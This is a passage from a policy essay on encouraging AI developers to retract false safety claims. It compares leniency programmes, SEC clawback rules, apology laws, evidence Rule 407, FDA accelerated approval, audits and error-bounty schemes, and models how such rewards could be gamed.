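A developer with a broken grader usually has no accomplice who could confess first, so the pressure to confess would have to come from someone else. An employee who knows about the fault could report it, an evaluation partner such as METR could publish a critical review, or an auditor could describe it in a report. Unlike cartel members, though, they have committed no offence and don't need immunity, and an evaluator depends on the developer for access. They would need a duty to speak or a reward for doing so.

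Other developers that rely on the same faulty test are more like accomplices, since any of them might discover the fault and announce it. But rewarding only the first to retract would work badly. Although one company's confession can expose a whole cartel, one developer's retraction leaves the others' false claims in place, and a regulator would want those retracted too.

### The Justice Department's offer to everyone else

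In 2016 the Justice Department began a trial programme that offered reduced penalties to companies that reported their own foreign bribery. In March 2026 it announced a single self-reporting policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The policy covers only crimes, so a developer whose false claim was an honest mistake would not normally need it, but it could matter to one that had knowingly deceived investors or customers.

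The US Justice Department promises not to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as serious involvement by senior managers or certain earlier offences. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the company pays no criminal fine but must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. The department makes its decision not to prosecute public.

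Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) also describes a "near miss" option for companies that don't fully qualify, for example because they reported in good faith but too late, or because there were aggravating circumstances. These companies normally get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor, and 50% to 75% off the bottom of the usual range of fines. If that range started at $40 million, a near-miss company would pay a fine of $10 million to $20 million, while a company that fully qualified would pay only the repayments.

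To qualify, a company has to report reasonably promptly and before there is an imminent threat of exposure or investigation. Andrews and colleagues cite an official who said in 2023 that the department had generally accepted reports made within about six months. The chemical company Albemarle took about nine months and did not qualify. The aviation company AAR reported after foreign media had written about irregularities and someone else had alerted the department, so its report did not count as voluntary. Both companies still got 45% off their fines for cooperating and making changes. These discounts are fair to companies that reform, but they also make waiting less risky.

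The department began a trial programme of rewards for whistleblowers in August 2024. A company that receives an internal report from a whistleblower can still qualify for the full benefit if it goes to the department as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving the report. This partly recreates the pressure inside a cartel, because the company knows that someone else has the information and a financial reason to pass it on.

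It is much less clear whether the policy has led more companies to report themselves. Neither the department's announcement nor Andrews and colleagues' history of the policy compares the number of reports before and after any version took effect. The published decisions not to prosecute show which companies came forward and avoided prosecution, but not how many would have reported themselves without the policy or how many stayed silent. The department made its offer more generous in 2023 and again in 2025, which may mean that earlier versions had attracted fewer companies than it hoped.

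Andrews and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies on whether to report themselves, write that some stay silent because the department may never find out, and because they expect a worthwhile discount for cooperating if it does. A company that confesses faces an investigation of unknown length, publicity and possibly private lawsuits.

### Does leniency need a threat behind it?

The evidence from all three programmes is consistent with leniency working mainly where companies already expect to be caught. That would explain why some polluters confessed after inspections, some cartel members applied for leniency once an investigation was open, and some companies kept quiet because they thought the Justice Department would never find out. It also agrees with the formal model, in which a discount changes nothing for a company that sees almost no chance of being caught.

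Recent changes at EPA may provide a better test. Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025) reports that EPA told staff in a December 2025 memo to seek compliance by the quickest and cheapest means, including incentives for companies to audit and report themselves. *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), a study of the agency's records by EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data, found that enforcement fell in 2025 under almost all the laws EPA administers. The agency disputes this. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports the agency's figures of 8,300 inspections, the second-highest total in eight years, and 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine. Concluded cases may have begun years earlier, so their number is a poor measure of how likely a polluter is to be caught now.

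If companies come to expect fewer inspections while the discounts stay the same, disclosures should fall, especially for serious violations. The 538 disclosures in fiscal 2025 can't show whether this has happened, because that year ended in September 2025, before the memo. If disclosures of serious violations don't fall over the next few years despite weaker enforcement, the threat of being caught matters less than these studies suggest.

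## What happens when correcting an error triggers the penalty?

Leniency programmes reduce the penalty for admitting an error, but under some other rules the penalty applies only once someone corrects the record. In practice, an American executive can keep a bonus earned on faulty accounts unless the company corrects them, and a patient may not know there are grounds to sue until the doctor apologises. Regulators responded to the bonus problem by attaching the penalty to more kinds of correction, while most American states responded to the apology problem by preventing apologies from being used as evidence in court.

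### Two ways to correct company accounts

A company that finds a serious error in last year's accounts must publish corrected figures in a restatement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes two kinds in its 2022 rule on executive pay. In a full or "Big R" restatement, the company has four business days to announce that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, and must then promptly amend them. This is very close to what a retraction would require of an AI developer. In a "little r" restatement, also called a revision, the company corrects the old figures the next time it publishes them, generally without a separate announcement.

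Revisions are meant for errors that were too small to matter in the years they occurred. In the SEC's example, a company adds $20 too much to a liability each year for five years. Each year's error is small, but removing the whole $100 in the fifth year would add $80 to that year's profit that belongs to earlier years. The company therefore revises the earlier years. If the $80 were also too small to matter, the company could make the whole correction in the fifth year without changing the earlier accounts.

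Managers are the first to judge whether an error is "material", meaning important enough to matter to investors. A common rule of thumb is 5% of earnings, but a smaller error can be material if, for instance, it let the company beat analysts' forecasts or raised the managers' own pay.

A clawback gives managers a personal interest in that judgment. It takes back bonuses and shares that executives would not have received if the accounts had been right. Congress introduced a limited version in 2002 for cases of misconduct. In 2010 it told the SEC to make all listed companies adopt clawbacks that also cover honest mistakes. Many companies adopted their own policies before the SEC acted. Under those policies, executives could lose their bonuses after a full restatement but not after a revision.

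### Executives with more to lose

Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, tested how senior finance executives would respond to a proposed restatement. The 112 participants had an average of 20 years' experience, and 58% were chief financial officers (Posner, 2015). Each imagined being the finance chief of a medical manufacturer whose auditor wanted to restate last year's accounts because the company had overvalued some equipment. The restatement would push earnings below analysts' forecasts, so the executive would have to pay back that year's incentive pay.

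Pyzoha varied the executives' incentive pay and the auditors' industry experience. Total pay was always $2.5 million, of which incentive pay was $1 million for half the executives and $2 million for the others. The auditors either had long experience in the industry or were fairly new to it. Pyzoha's 2013 dissertation, an earlier version of the study, analyses the 60 participants who correctly recalled the details of the case. The table gives their average stated likelihood of agreeing to restate.

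| Auditor | $1 million at stake | $2 million at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced in the industry | 40% | 35% |
| New to the industry | 45% | 20% |

When the auditor was less experienced, doubling the money at stake more than halved the executives' willingness to restate, but when the auditor was experienced, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. About half the executives defended their position by calling the choice of accounting method subjective, although Pyzoha had told them that the auditor's method might be sounder. They were also protecting more than their own reputations, since a junior manager at a subsidiary had made the mistake in the scenario.

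Every participant faced a clawback, so the experiment can't show how willing they would have been to accept a correction without one. It does show that people resist a correction more when it costs them more and they can plausibly doubt the person proposing it. Both conditions could easily hold at an AI company. Developers could plausibly doubt an auditor because a "very low" risk rating is at least as debatable as the value of used equipment, and few auditors have much experience with weapons tests.

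### Better accounts or fewer admissions?

Clawbacks may still do more good than harm. Chan, Chen and colleagues studied 343 companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks by 2009 (*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, 2012). The companies eventually restated their earnings for 11.9% of the years before adoption and 1.3% of the years after. Restatements were also becoming rarer elsewhere, but the adopters' odds of restating fell by about 77% relative to companies without clawbacks, and by about 70% relative to similar companies.

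Chan and colleagues conclude that clawbacks made executives more careful. Companies that adopted them had previously been slightly more likely than others to misstate their earnings, which counts against the idea that only companies with good accounts adopted them. After adoption, share prices responded more strongly to these companies' earnings announcements, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. Auditors also charged them less and finished sooner, possibly because there were fewer errors to find or because the auditors checked less carefully.

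The finance professor Denis discussed the pitfalls of clawback policies in a reply, *Mandatory Clawback Provisions, Information Disclosure, and the Regulation of Securities Market*. Fewer restatements are good news only if they reflect fewer errors, and executives who would lose money by restating have a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

Evidence suggests that some companies do avoid restating. Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, found that 29% of revisions met at least one standard test for a material error, so the companies arguably should have issued full restatements. These suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when managers faced a clawback. The pattern was especially clear where the company could take back pay without proving misconduct, as the 2010 act required.

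Investors were slow to notice material revisions. In an earlier draft, which Thompson summarised in *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), material revisions hurt share prices more than immaterial ones over the month of the announcement, but not in the first three days. AI developers' silent changes are even harder to notice because no securities filing records them.

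Managers can avoid a full restatement without lying. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined letters in which companies defended to the SEC their decisions not to issue one. In most cases, managers had called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. They tended to admit the error's size and argue that it didn't matter.

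Clawbacks probably have both effects. The increase in suspect revisions is small compared with the fall in restatements that Chan and colleagues found, so relabelling alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But none of these studies can count the errors that executives noticed and never corrected.

### Why the 2022 rule covers both kinds

By 2020, about 76% of corrections to earlier accounts were revisions. The SEC adopted its clawback rule in October 2022 and applied it to revisions as well as full restatements, partly because executives could otherwise avoid repayment by calling a correction a revision. It excluded corrections made entirely in the current year, since these don't change the old accounts.

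Commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) objected that the 2010 act did not require the SEC to include revisions, and that companies might have to review executives' pay over errors that had not affected that pay. Some investors wanted the rule to also make companies explain publicly why they considered an error immaterial. The SEC thought these explanations would be long and of limited use, and relied on auditors to challenge bad judgments.

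The rule also makes delay less useful. Companies must recover excess pay from the three years before the date they decided, or reasonably should have decided, that a restatement was necessary. An executive therefore can't protect an old bonus by dragging out the investigation. However, the "reasonably should have" test only sets the date, so executives can still gain by arguing that an error doesn't need a restatement.

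Since then, companies have reported fewer corrections. They must tick a box on the cover of the annual report if it corrects an error in earlier accounts, and National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) reports that 289 did so in 2024 and 235 in 2025. Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) counts 142 in the first half of 2026, down from 169 a year earlier and 206 the year before that. The 2024 figures were probably unusually high, because the SEC had sanctioned the auditor BF Borgers, and new auditors were rechecking its former clients' accounts. Corrections made entirely in the current year don't require a tick, so the count would also fall if companies had switched to those.

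Few executives have had to repay anything. Companies ticked 666 boxes in those two and a half years and disclosed 14 recoveries. In one recovery, Macy's took back $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses.

Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger provide the best evidence that the rule has improved companies' accounts. In a working paper described in Richter's *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting* (2025), they compared companies that the rule forced to adopt clawbacks with companies that already had them. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results sooner. Chan's voluntary adopters had paid their auditors less, so the higher fees in this study are a better sign of extra checking. Schonberger cautioned in Leeds School of Business' *After new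 SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) that errors often take years to surface, so it is too early to tell whether companies are making fewer.

*The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) found that shares in companies without clawbacks rose by 0.6% around the announcement of the proposed rule, apparently because investors expected a benefit.

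If an AI developer cut managers' bonuses whenever it retracted one of their system cards, the managers would probably prepare the cards more carefully. They would also have a reason to argue for a minor correction, a silent change or no change at all instead of a retraction. Applying the same penalty to every public correction would remove the incentive to choose a milder label, but managers could still protect their bonuses by leaving the error alone.

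### Apologies that can't be used in court

Doctors who harm a patient by mistake have often kept quiet for fear that an apology would be used as evidence in a lawsuit. To encourage them to speak, 39 American states had passed apology laws by 2019. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened to you", but some also protect admissions of fault. Supporters hoped that patients who got an apology would be less angry and less likely to sue.

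McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested the effect of apology laws using eight years of claims from a large national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or the average payment. For other doctors, the laws raised the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. McMichael and colleagues conclude that, on balance, apology laws increase doctors' liability risk.

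They attribute this to doctors knowing things their patients don't. Someone who wakes from an operation with a new injury already suspects a mistake, but a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may have no idea until the doctor apologises. Under the law, the patient can't quote the apology at trial but can still request the medical records and hire an expert, who may find the mistake independently.

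The study has no data on individual apologies, but a later paper is consistent with its findings. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) found that the laws raised malpractice premiums by 10% to 16% in three specialties. Obstetricians paid about $7,200 more a year and internists about $1,700 more.

A retraction, like an apology to a patient who suspected nothing, can reveal an error to the people it affected. Customers who relied on a false weapons claim may not learn they were misled until the developer tells them. Even if a rule kept the retraction notice out of court, they could still ask for the test records.

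### Michigan offered money too

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating injuries promptly and telling patients what it found. If the care had been unreasonable, it apologised and offered compensation. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the program was fully implemented. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and total liability costs per encounter fell by about 59%.

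These figures can't prove that the programme caused the improvement, because there was no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) later found smaller benefits in Massachusetts, where they compared four hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with others that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures showed no clear change, and liability did not get worse at any of them.

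The Massachusetts hospitals also rarely had to pay. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of the programmes' cases did not qualify for compensation, and that the median payment in the rest was $75,000. Only 5% of cases led to a claim or lawsuit.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an apology law leaves the patient with a known injury and no money. Suing may then be the only way to pay for further treatment. Michigan offered compensation before the patient had to sue, and its investigation gave patients with weak cases a reason to drop them. The health system could make these offers easily because it employed its doctors and owned the company that insured them. An independent doctor covered by an outside insurer can apologise but usually can't promise a payment. State law also helped by requiring patients to give notice about six months before suing.

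The comparison is not entirely fair to apology laws, because they covered doctors in most of the country, including many who had no interest in admitting mistakes, while the hospitals had chosen disclosure and trained staff for it. The cautious conclusion is that hospitals can disclose errors and offer compensation without increasing their liability, and that doing so may reduce it.

An AI developer could follow Michigan by offering a remedy with its retraction, such as a refund, a free retest or help installing extra safeguards. This would work best with business customers who relied on the claim under a contract. Compensating the public for a greater risk of attack would be much harder. One false claim can also reach thousands of customers at once, whereas a hospital usually negotiates with one patient at a time.

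### Would a withdrawn system card be kept out of court?

American courts already protect some people who fix a danger after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. A shop can therefore install a handrail after a customer falls without giving the customer evidence that the stairs were unsafe. The customer may still use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a handrail was feasible if the shop disputes that.

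Suppose someone uses the model from the invented weapons case to hurt people in March, and the developer withdraws its false claim in June. The victims sue for negligence and want to show the jury the retraction. The developer would argue that withdrawing the claim is like issuing a new warning, which courts often treat as a protected measure. Had the hospitals and agencies using the model received that warning in February, they might have added safeguards that prevented the attack. Admitting the retraction as evidence would also discourage the next developer from publishing one, which the rule is mainly meant to prevent.

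The victims would reply that a retraction is an admission as well as a repair. An owner who adds a handrail may just be cautious, without conceding anything about the old stairs, but a developer that writes "the grading was broken" has described its own fault. Courts have often refused to extend Rule 407 to investigations after an accident. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to protect a manufacturer's tests after a crash. A judge could therefore exclude the withdrawal and still let the jury see the explanation. That would encourage developers to withdraw claims without giving the reason, which readers need most.

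Since 1997, federal Rule 407 has expressly covered only measures taken after the injury. If the attack happened in August, two months after the retraction, the rule would not exclude the notice, although the developer might want the jury to see that it had warned people. Some courts also deny protection for measures the law required, reasoning that the defendant would have had to take them anyway. A developer that retracts because securities law requires it to could therefore have less protection than one that retracts voluntarily.

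Rule 407 would probably help the developer least in a case about the false claim itself, because the state would use the retraction to prove that the January statement was untrue, which the rule does not forbid. The developer could answer that publishing a false statement is "culpable conduct", which the rule bars the state from using a retraction to prove. But if the developer still insisted that the claim had been true, the state could use the retraction to contradict it. A case under California's SB 53 would normally be in state court, under California's own version of the rule, which covers negligence and culpable conduct.

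The developer therefore has a good argument for excluding the withdrawal from a negligence trial over an earlier injury, and a weaker argument for excluding the explanation. In a case about deception, it has a poor argument for excluding either. Rule 407 also applies only to evidence at trial, so it would not stop a state from citing the retraction in a subpoena or a customer from reading it and consulting a lawyer.

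## Could false claims be removed without rewarding the developer?

A regulator could remove false safety claims without rewarding developers for retracting them. It could make claims expire unless the developer renews them, penalise developers that are slow to correct false claims, or help outsiders find errors.

### Claims with an expiry date

Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which audit findings expire. An auditor who confirmed that a developer's filters stop nearly all weapons requests would tie that finding to specific conditions, such as the model version and filter settings. Automated monitoring would track the settings that can change overnight, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. If the filter settings changed, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove it false.

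This suits claims that go out of date, but it helps less with the invented weapons claim, which was false from the start and so wouldn't lapse because of a later change to the model. A fixed expiry date would help more. If developers had to repeat the test every year with a newly checked grader, the January claim would end by the following January even if nobody had noticed the fault, though that is still seven months after the engineer found the fault.

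The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a similar arrangement since 1992. It can give "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run further trials. If those fail, the approval should end, but it stays in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

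The FDA approved Makena, a synthetic hormone, in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. A later trial did not confirm a benefit, and the agency's drug reviewers proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Until then, doctors could keep prescribing a drug with no confirmed benefit and with side effects that, according to Fortune (2023), include blood clots and depression.

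### Why drug companies withdrew "voluntarily"

Most companies don't fight that hard. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) reviewed 18 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. In 16 cases the later trial failed, and in the other two the company never completed it. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of the 18 uses, the FDA had revoked one over the manufacturer's objection, and six remained approved. Withdrawals typically came about 1.6 years after the bad result.

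In April 2021 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about six of these uses. The advisers voted to withdraw two, one by five votes to four, and the companies gave up both in July. They voted to keep the other four, which were all still approved that month. Fortune reports that before Makena, companies had pulled drugs of this kind only after the FDA made clear that it would otherwise order their removal. So the companies seem to have withdrawn because they expected to lose, and the FDA did not need to reward them.

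Withdrawing also cost the cancer drugs' makers less, because nearly all of those drugs stayed on sale for other uses, whereas Makena had no other approved use. But cost can't be the whole explanation, since olaratumab was withdrawn fastest, three months after the bad result, though it had no other approved use either.

The FDA could threaten these companies because it knew about the failures. The law required the trials, and the results came out. A regulator doesn't know when a grader is broken, so the drug cases support compulsory retesting more than they support expiry dates.

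Retesting also has to start early. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) studied 31 withdrawn uses of cancer drugs. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way when the FDA approved the drug, and 7.3 years if it wasn't, though the times varied widely in both groups. Nine of the 31 uses were withdrawn because there were no confirmatory data. Deadlines alone don't prevent delays. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their deadlines.

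Congress tightened the law on accelerated approval in 2022. According to a legal commentary published by JD Supra, manufacturers could still expect an adequate chance to propose solutions before losing an approval. The total number of withdrawn cancer uses was 31 in both August 2024 and August 2025, so the new law has not yet led to many removals, although there may also have been fewer failures to act on.

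An AI regulator could avoid some of these delays by making claims lapse by default and requiring developers to schedule the retest before they publish. But a developer could keep selling its model after a claim lapsed, unlike a drug company, which loses sales when it loses an approval. The developer would hurry to renew the claim only if customers or regulators insisted on a current one. It also wouldn't have to explain whether the old claim was wrong. It could let the weapons claim lapse in January and never tell the hospital that had relied on it.

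Even an official withdrawal doesn't reach everyone. Gyawali and colleagues found that a leading set of American cancer guidelines still recommended bevacizumab for breast cancer in May 2021, although the FDA had revoked its approval for that use.

### A duty to correct

Lawmakers could require developers to correct their false safety claims. A developer that learned one of its published claims was wrong would have to say so publicly within a set time or pay a penalty that grew with the delay. Securities law already imposes a similar duty for statements that matter to investors. A wider duty would also protect customers and the public, and developers would get no reward for complying beyond avoiding the penalty.

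Suppose the law allowed 30 days to publish a notice. In the weapons case, the enforcer would have to prove that the claim was wrong in January, that the error was important enough to count, that the company knew about it, and that 30 days later it had still not published a notice. Test records would probably settle whether the claim was wrong, but they would help less with a rating such as "very low risk", because the company could say that experts disagree.

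Proving when the company knew is harder, because engineers rarely discover a fault all at once. Suppose one of them notices three odd grades on 2 June, rechecks 50 answers on 20 June, tells a manager on 1 July and finishes a full rerun on 10 August. The deadline could be as early as 2 July or as late as 9 September, depending on which of these events counts as knowledge.

If the clock starts only when a senior manager knows, the enforcer needs evidence of what that person read or heard, and managers have a reason not to ask. It could instead start when any employee has reasonable grounds for suspicion, as it does under the environmental audit policy, but the company may then have to publish before it knows whether the grades were wrong. Lawmakers could set two deadlines, a short one for warning readers that a claim is under review and a longer one for the result. They could also require companies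 to log doubts about published claims as staff raise them. A dated entry is easier to prove than a conversation, though staff may write less in a log that could end up in court.

The penalty would have to be far larger than New York's $1,000 a day for failing to correct registration details. Over a year, New York's penalty would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

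The bigger problem is that a penalty for delay doesn't reveal the error. The enforcer has no case unless an employee speaks up or an inspector finds the test records. A duty to retract promptly also gives developers a reason not to recheck their old claims, just as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing.

### Auditors and independent researchers

Auditors with inside access can see much of what the developer sees. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to move soon to the second of their four levels of assurance, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. The auditors' access can include training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor could then discover that the grader was broken by grading a sample of the weapons answers by hand, but only if the auditor chose to check that test. Auditors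 could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is feasible yet.

An auditor who depends on the developer for work may also hesitate to report what it finds. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit. That is fair, but a developer could learn from a draft audit that its grader was broken, publish a retraction the day before the final version, and appear to have found the fault itself.

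Independent researchers usually have to test the released model from the outside. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists the main obstacles: AI researchers have no established habit of reporting flaws, few channels for doing so, and no legal protection. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

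The existing reporting channels are confusing. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. A researcher who finds a trick that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. The paper introduces a new form, also called FLARE-AI, that was designed with advice from 49 experts and can send one report to several developers and incident databases at once.

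The form is for reporting flaws, meaning conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A false sentence in a system card doesn't meet that definition. A researcher who gets real weapons help from the model can report it, but someone still has to notice that the report contradicts the card. Adding a question to the form about which published claims the flaw contradicts would be an easy improvement.

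Outside researchers will miss some errors no matter how good the form is. For instance, they could not have discovered that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, because they had no access to those platforms. They also can't tell that a claim rests on a broken test if the claim happens to be true.

### Paying people to find errors

Software companies often pay hackers who report security holes. Since February 2024, the ERROR project at the University of Bern has tried the same approach with influential scientific papers, initially in psychology. Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors they find are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds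 only minor errors or none.

ERROR planned to review 100 papers in four years. By August 2024, authors had agreed to take part for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. In his July 2025 blog post *The ERROR project*, project leader Malte Elson counted four published reviews after about 17 months. At that rate, the project would complete about 11 in four years.

One of the four reviews found a major error in a 2018 paper on regional racial bias and police use of lethal force, and the error affected a core conclusion. ERROR (2025) recommended that the authors seek a correction. One author announced the finding publicly, and colleagues praised the response as a model for others.

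Four papers are too few to show how common such errors are, especially since authors who suspected a serious mistake had good reason to refuse consent. ERROR asks for consent partly because authors often hold the only copy of the data and code. Its payments do little to persuade reluctant authors, because an author with a serious error earns 250 francs less than one without. A regulator that wanted to pay people to find errors in safety claims would therefore have to make developers hand over the test records.

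Some checks need only published material. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a project that looks for errors and misconduct in published trial results. The project's first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines had cited the flawed trials.

But someone still has to act on what the checkers find. ERROR relayed a report in the medical journal BMJ by researchers who had alerted journals in 2019 to serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, the journals had retracted only 22 of them. Outside checks of AI safety claims could also lead to few retractions if the developer alone decides whether to retract.

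### How the alternatives compare

| Method | Does it reach errors only the developer can see? | Does it discourage publishing claims? | Does it work better with leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Ends the claim without revealing the error | Yes, if renewal is expensive | Only if the developer stays liable after the claim lapses |
| Duty to correct | Only after a leak or an inspection | Yes, especially specific claims | Yes, for corrections that are already late |
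| Audits with inside access | Some of them | Less, if auditors also examine risks the developer doesn't mention | Yes |
| Flaw reports | No | Somewhat, since specific claims are easier to contradict | Yes |
| Payment for finding errors | Only if developers must share their records | Probably, if only published claims attract checkers | Yes |

A developer can avoid most of these burdens by publishing fewer or vaguer claims. Audits are the main exception, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and also compare its practices with regulations and industry standards. A developer that published nothing about weapons would still have to answer an auditor's questions about them.

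Audits, flaw reports and payments for finding errors all raise the chance of exposure, and leniency works poorly when that chance is low. In the earlier example of a minor false claim, retracting cost the developer less than keeping the claim only if the chance of exposure was above about 18%. Waiving the $1 million fine lowered that threshold to about 9%. Suppose the chance is now 5%, and better audits would raise it to 12%. Neither the audits nor the waiver would be enough alone, but together they would make retraction cheaper.

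Expiry dates can weaken the incentive that leniency gives developers to retract false claims. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being exposed over a year, but its claim will lapse in three months, so the chance of exposure before then is only about 5%. If exposure after the lapse would not harm it, the developer does better to wait, even if the regulator would waive the whole fine. The regulator could prevent this by keeping developers liable for lapsed claims and requiring them to state at each renewal whether the old result was sound.

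A duty to correct creates a similar problem once the deadline has passed. A developer that is two months late is certain to owe the penalty if it confesses, but may avoid it by staying silent. A reduced penalty for late confessions would give it a reason to come forward. But if the reduction is too generous, developers will have little reason to meet the deadline.

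## What rule would reward retraction without rewarding carelessness?

If regulators are lenient with developers that withdraw false claims, developers have less reason to get their claims right in the first place. A reward for retraction could then increase retractions simply because developers were making more mistakes.

### When skipping the check pays

Suppose a thorough check of a safety claim costs $1 million and catches every error. Without the check, the claim is false 20% of the time, and a false claim brings in $8 million of extra business before the developer withdraws it. Under full leniency, the regulator waives the fine and lets the developer keep the money. By skipping the check, the developer saves $1 million and earns an average of $1.6 million (20% of $8 million) from false claims the check would have caught.

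Taking back the $8 million is not enough, because the developer still saves $1 million on each claim it doesn't check. Skipping the check loses money only if the regulator also charges more than $5 million for each retracted claim. The developer retracts one unchecked claim in five, so a $5 million charge averages $1 million per unchecked claim. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million.

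Real checks sometimes miss things, so a $5 million charge for every retraction would also penalize careful developers. A fairer rule would waive the fine only for developers that can prove they did the check. A developer that skipped it would pay the full fine, which again has to be more than $5 million.

Both versions assume that the false claim is always discovered, but a careless developer facing a large bill would rather stay silent. If outsiders expose only 20% of false claims, the fine for an exposed claim has to exceed $57 million, on top of the $8 million, to make skipping the check unprofitable. If they expose half, $18 million is enough. The European Union could fine a company $57 million if its worldwide turnover was at least $1.9 billion, but the American state laws on frontier AI allow at most $3 million per violation. Requiring proof of a check therefore keeps leniency from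 making carelessness more attractive, but making carelessness unprofitable also requires audits and larger fines.

Developers could also run a token check just to have proof that they checked. Brundage and colleagues describe how the European Union handles a similar problem with consumer products. Manufacturers may declare their own products safe, but they must test them against agreed standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility if a product later proves unsafe. AI developers have no agreed standard for checking a weapons test, so for now an auditor would have to judge whether the check was serious.

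### Other ways to abuse a reward

A developer could retract trivial errors to earn credit. It might announce a dozen half-point corrections to its coding scores, then ask for leniency over a false claim about weapons. Regulators can prevent this by giving leniency only for the claim being retracted. Retracting a harmless error would then earn no leniency of any value, because nobody would have fined the developer for it. The developer could still use its long list of corrections to impress customers.

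A developer could also delay a retraction until after a launch. Suppose an engineer finds the broken grader on 1 June, the company releases a new model on 20 June, and the retraction appears on 1 July. Customers would have chosen the new model while still trusting the old result. It would help to start the retraction deadline when any employee has reasonable grounds for doubt, and to refuse leniency to a developer that launches a model on the strength of a claim it already doubts. But the developer could still put off rechecking the grader until after the launch, so it would also have to commit to recheck dates in advance.

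A developer could also retract just before someone else exposes the error. If a journalist sends questions on Monday and the developer retracts on Tuesday, the retraction is hardly voluntary. The regulator should therefore refuse a full waiver once an outsider has raised the problem with the developer or the authorities. Researchers could protect themselves by sending the regulator a dated copy of their findings before they contact the company. The rule would still miss a developer that retracts because of a rumour nobody can prove it heard. A partial waiver for late retractions is defensible, since readers still learn of the error sooner.

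Finally, a developer could present a weakened promise as a correction. A regulator can exclude such changes by requiring the notice to quote a factual statement and explain why it was wrong when published.

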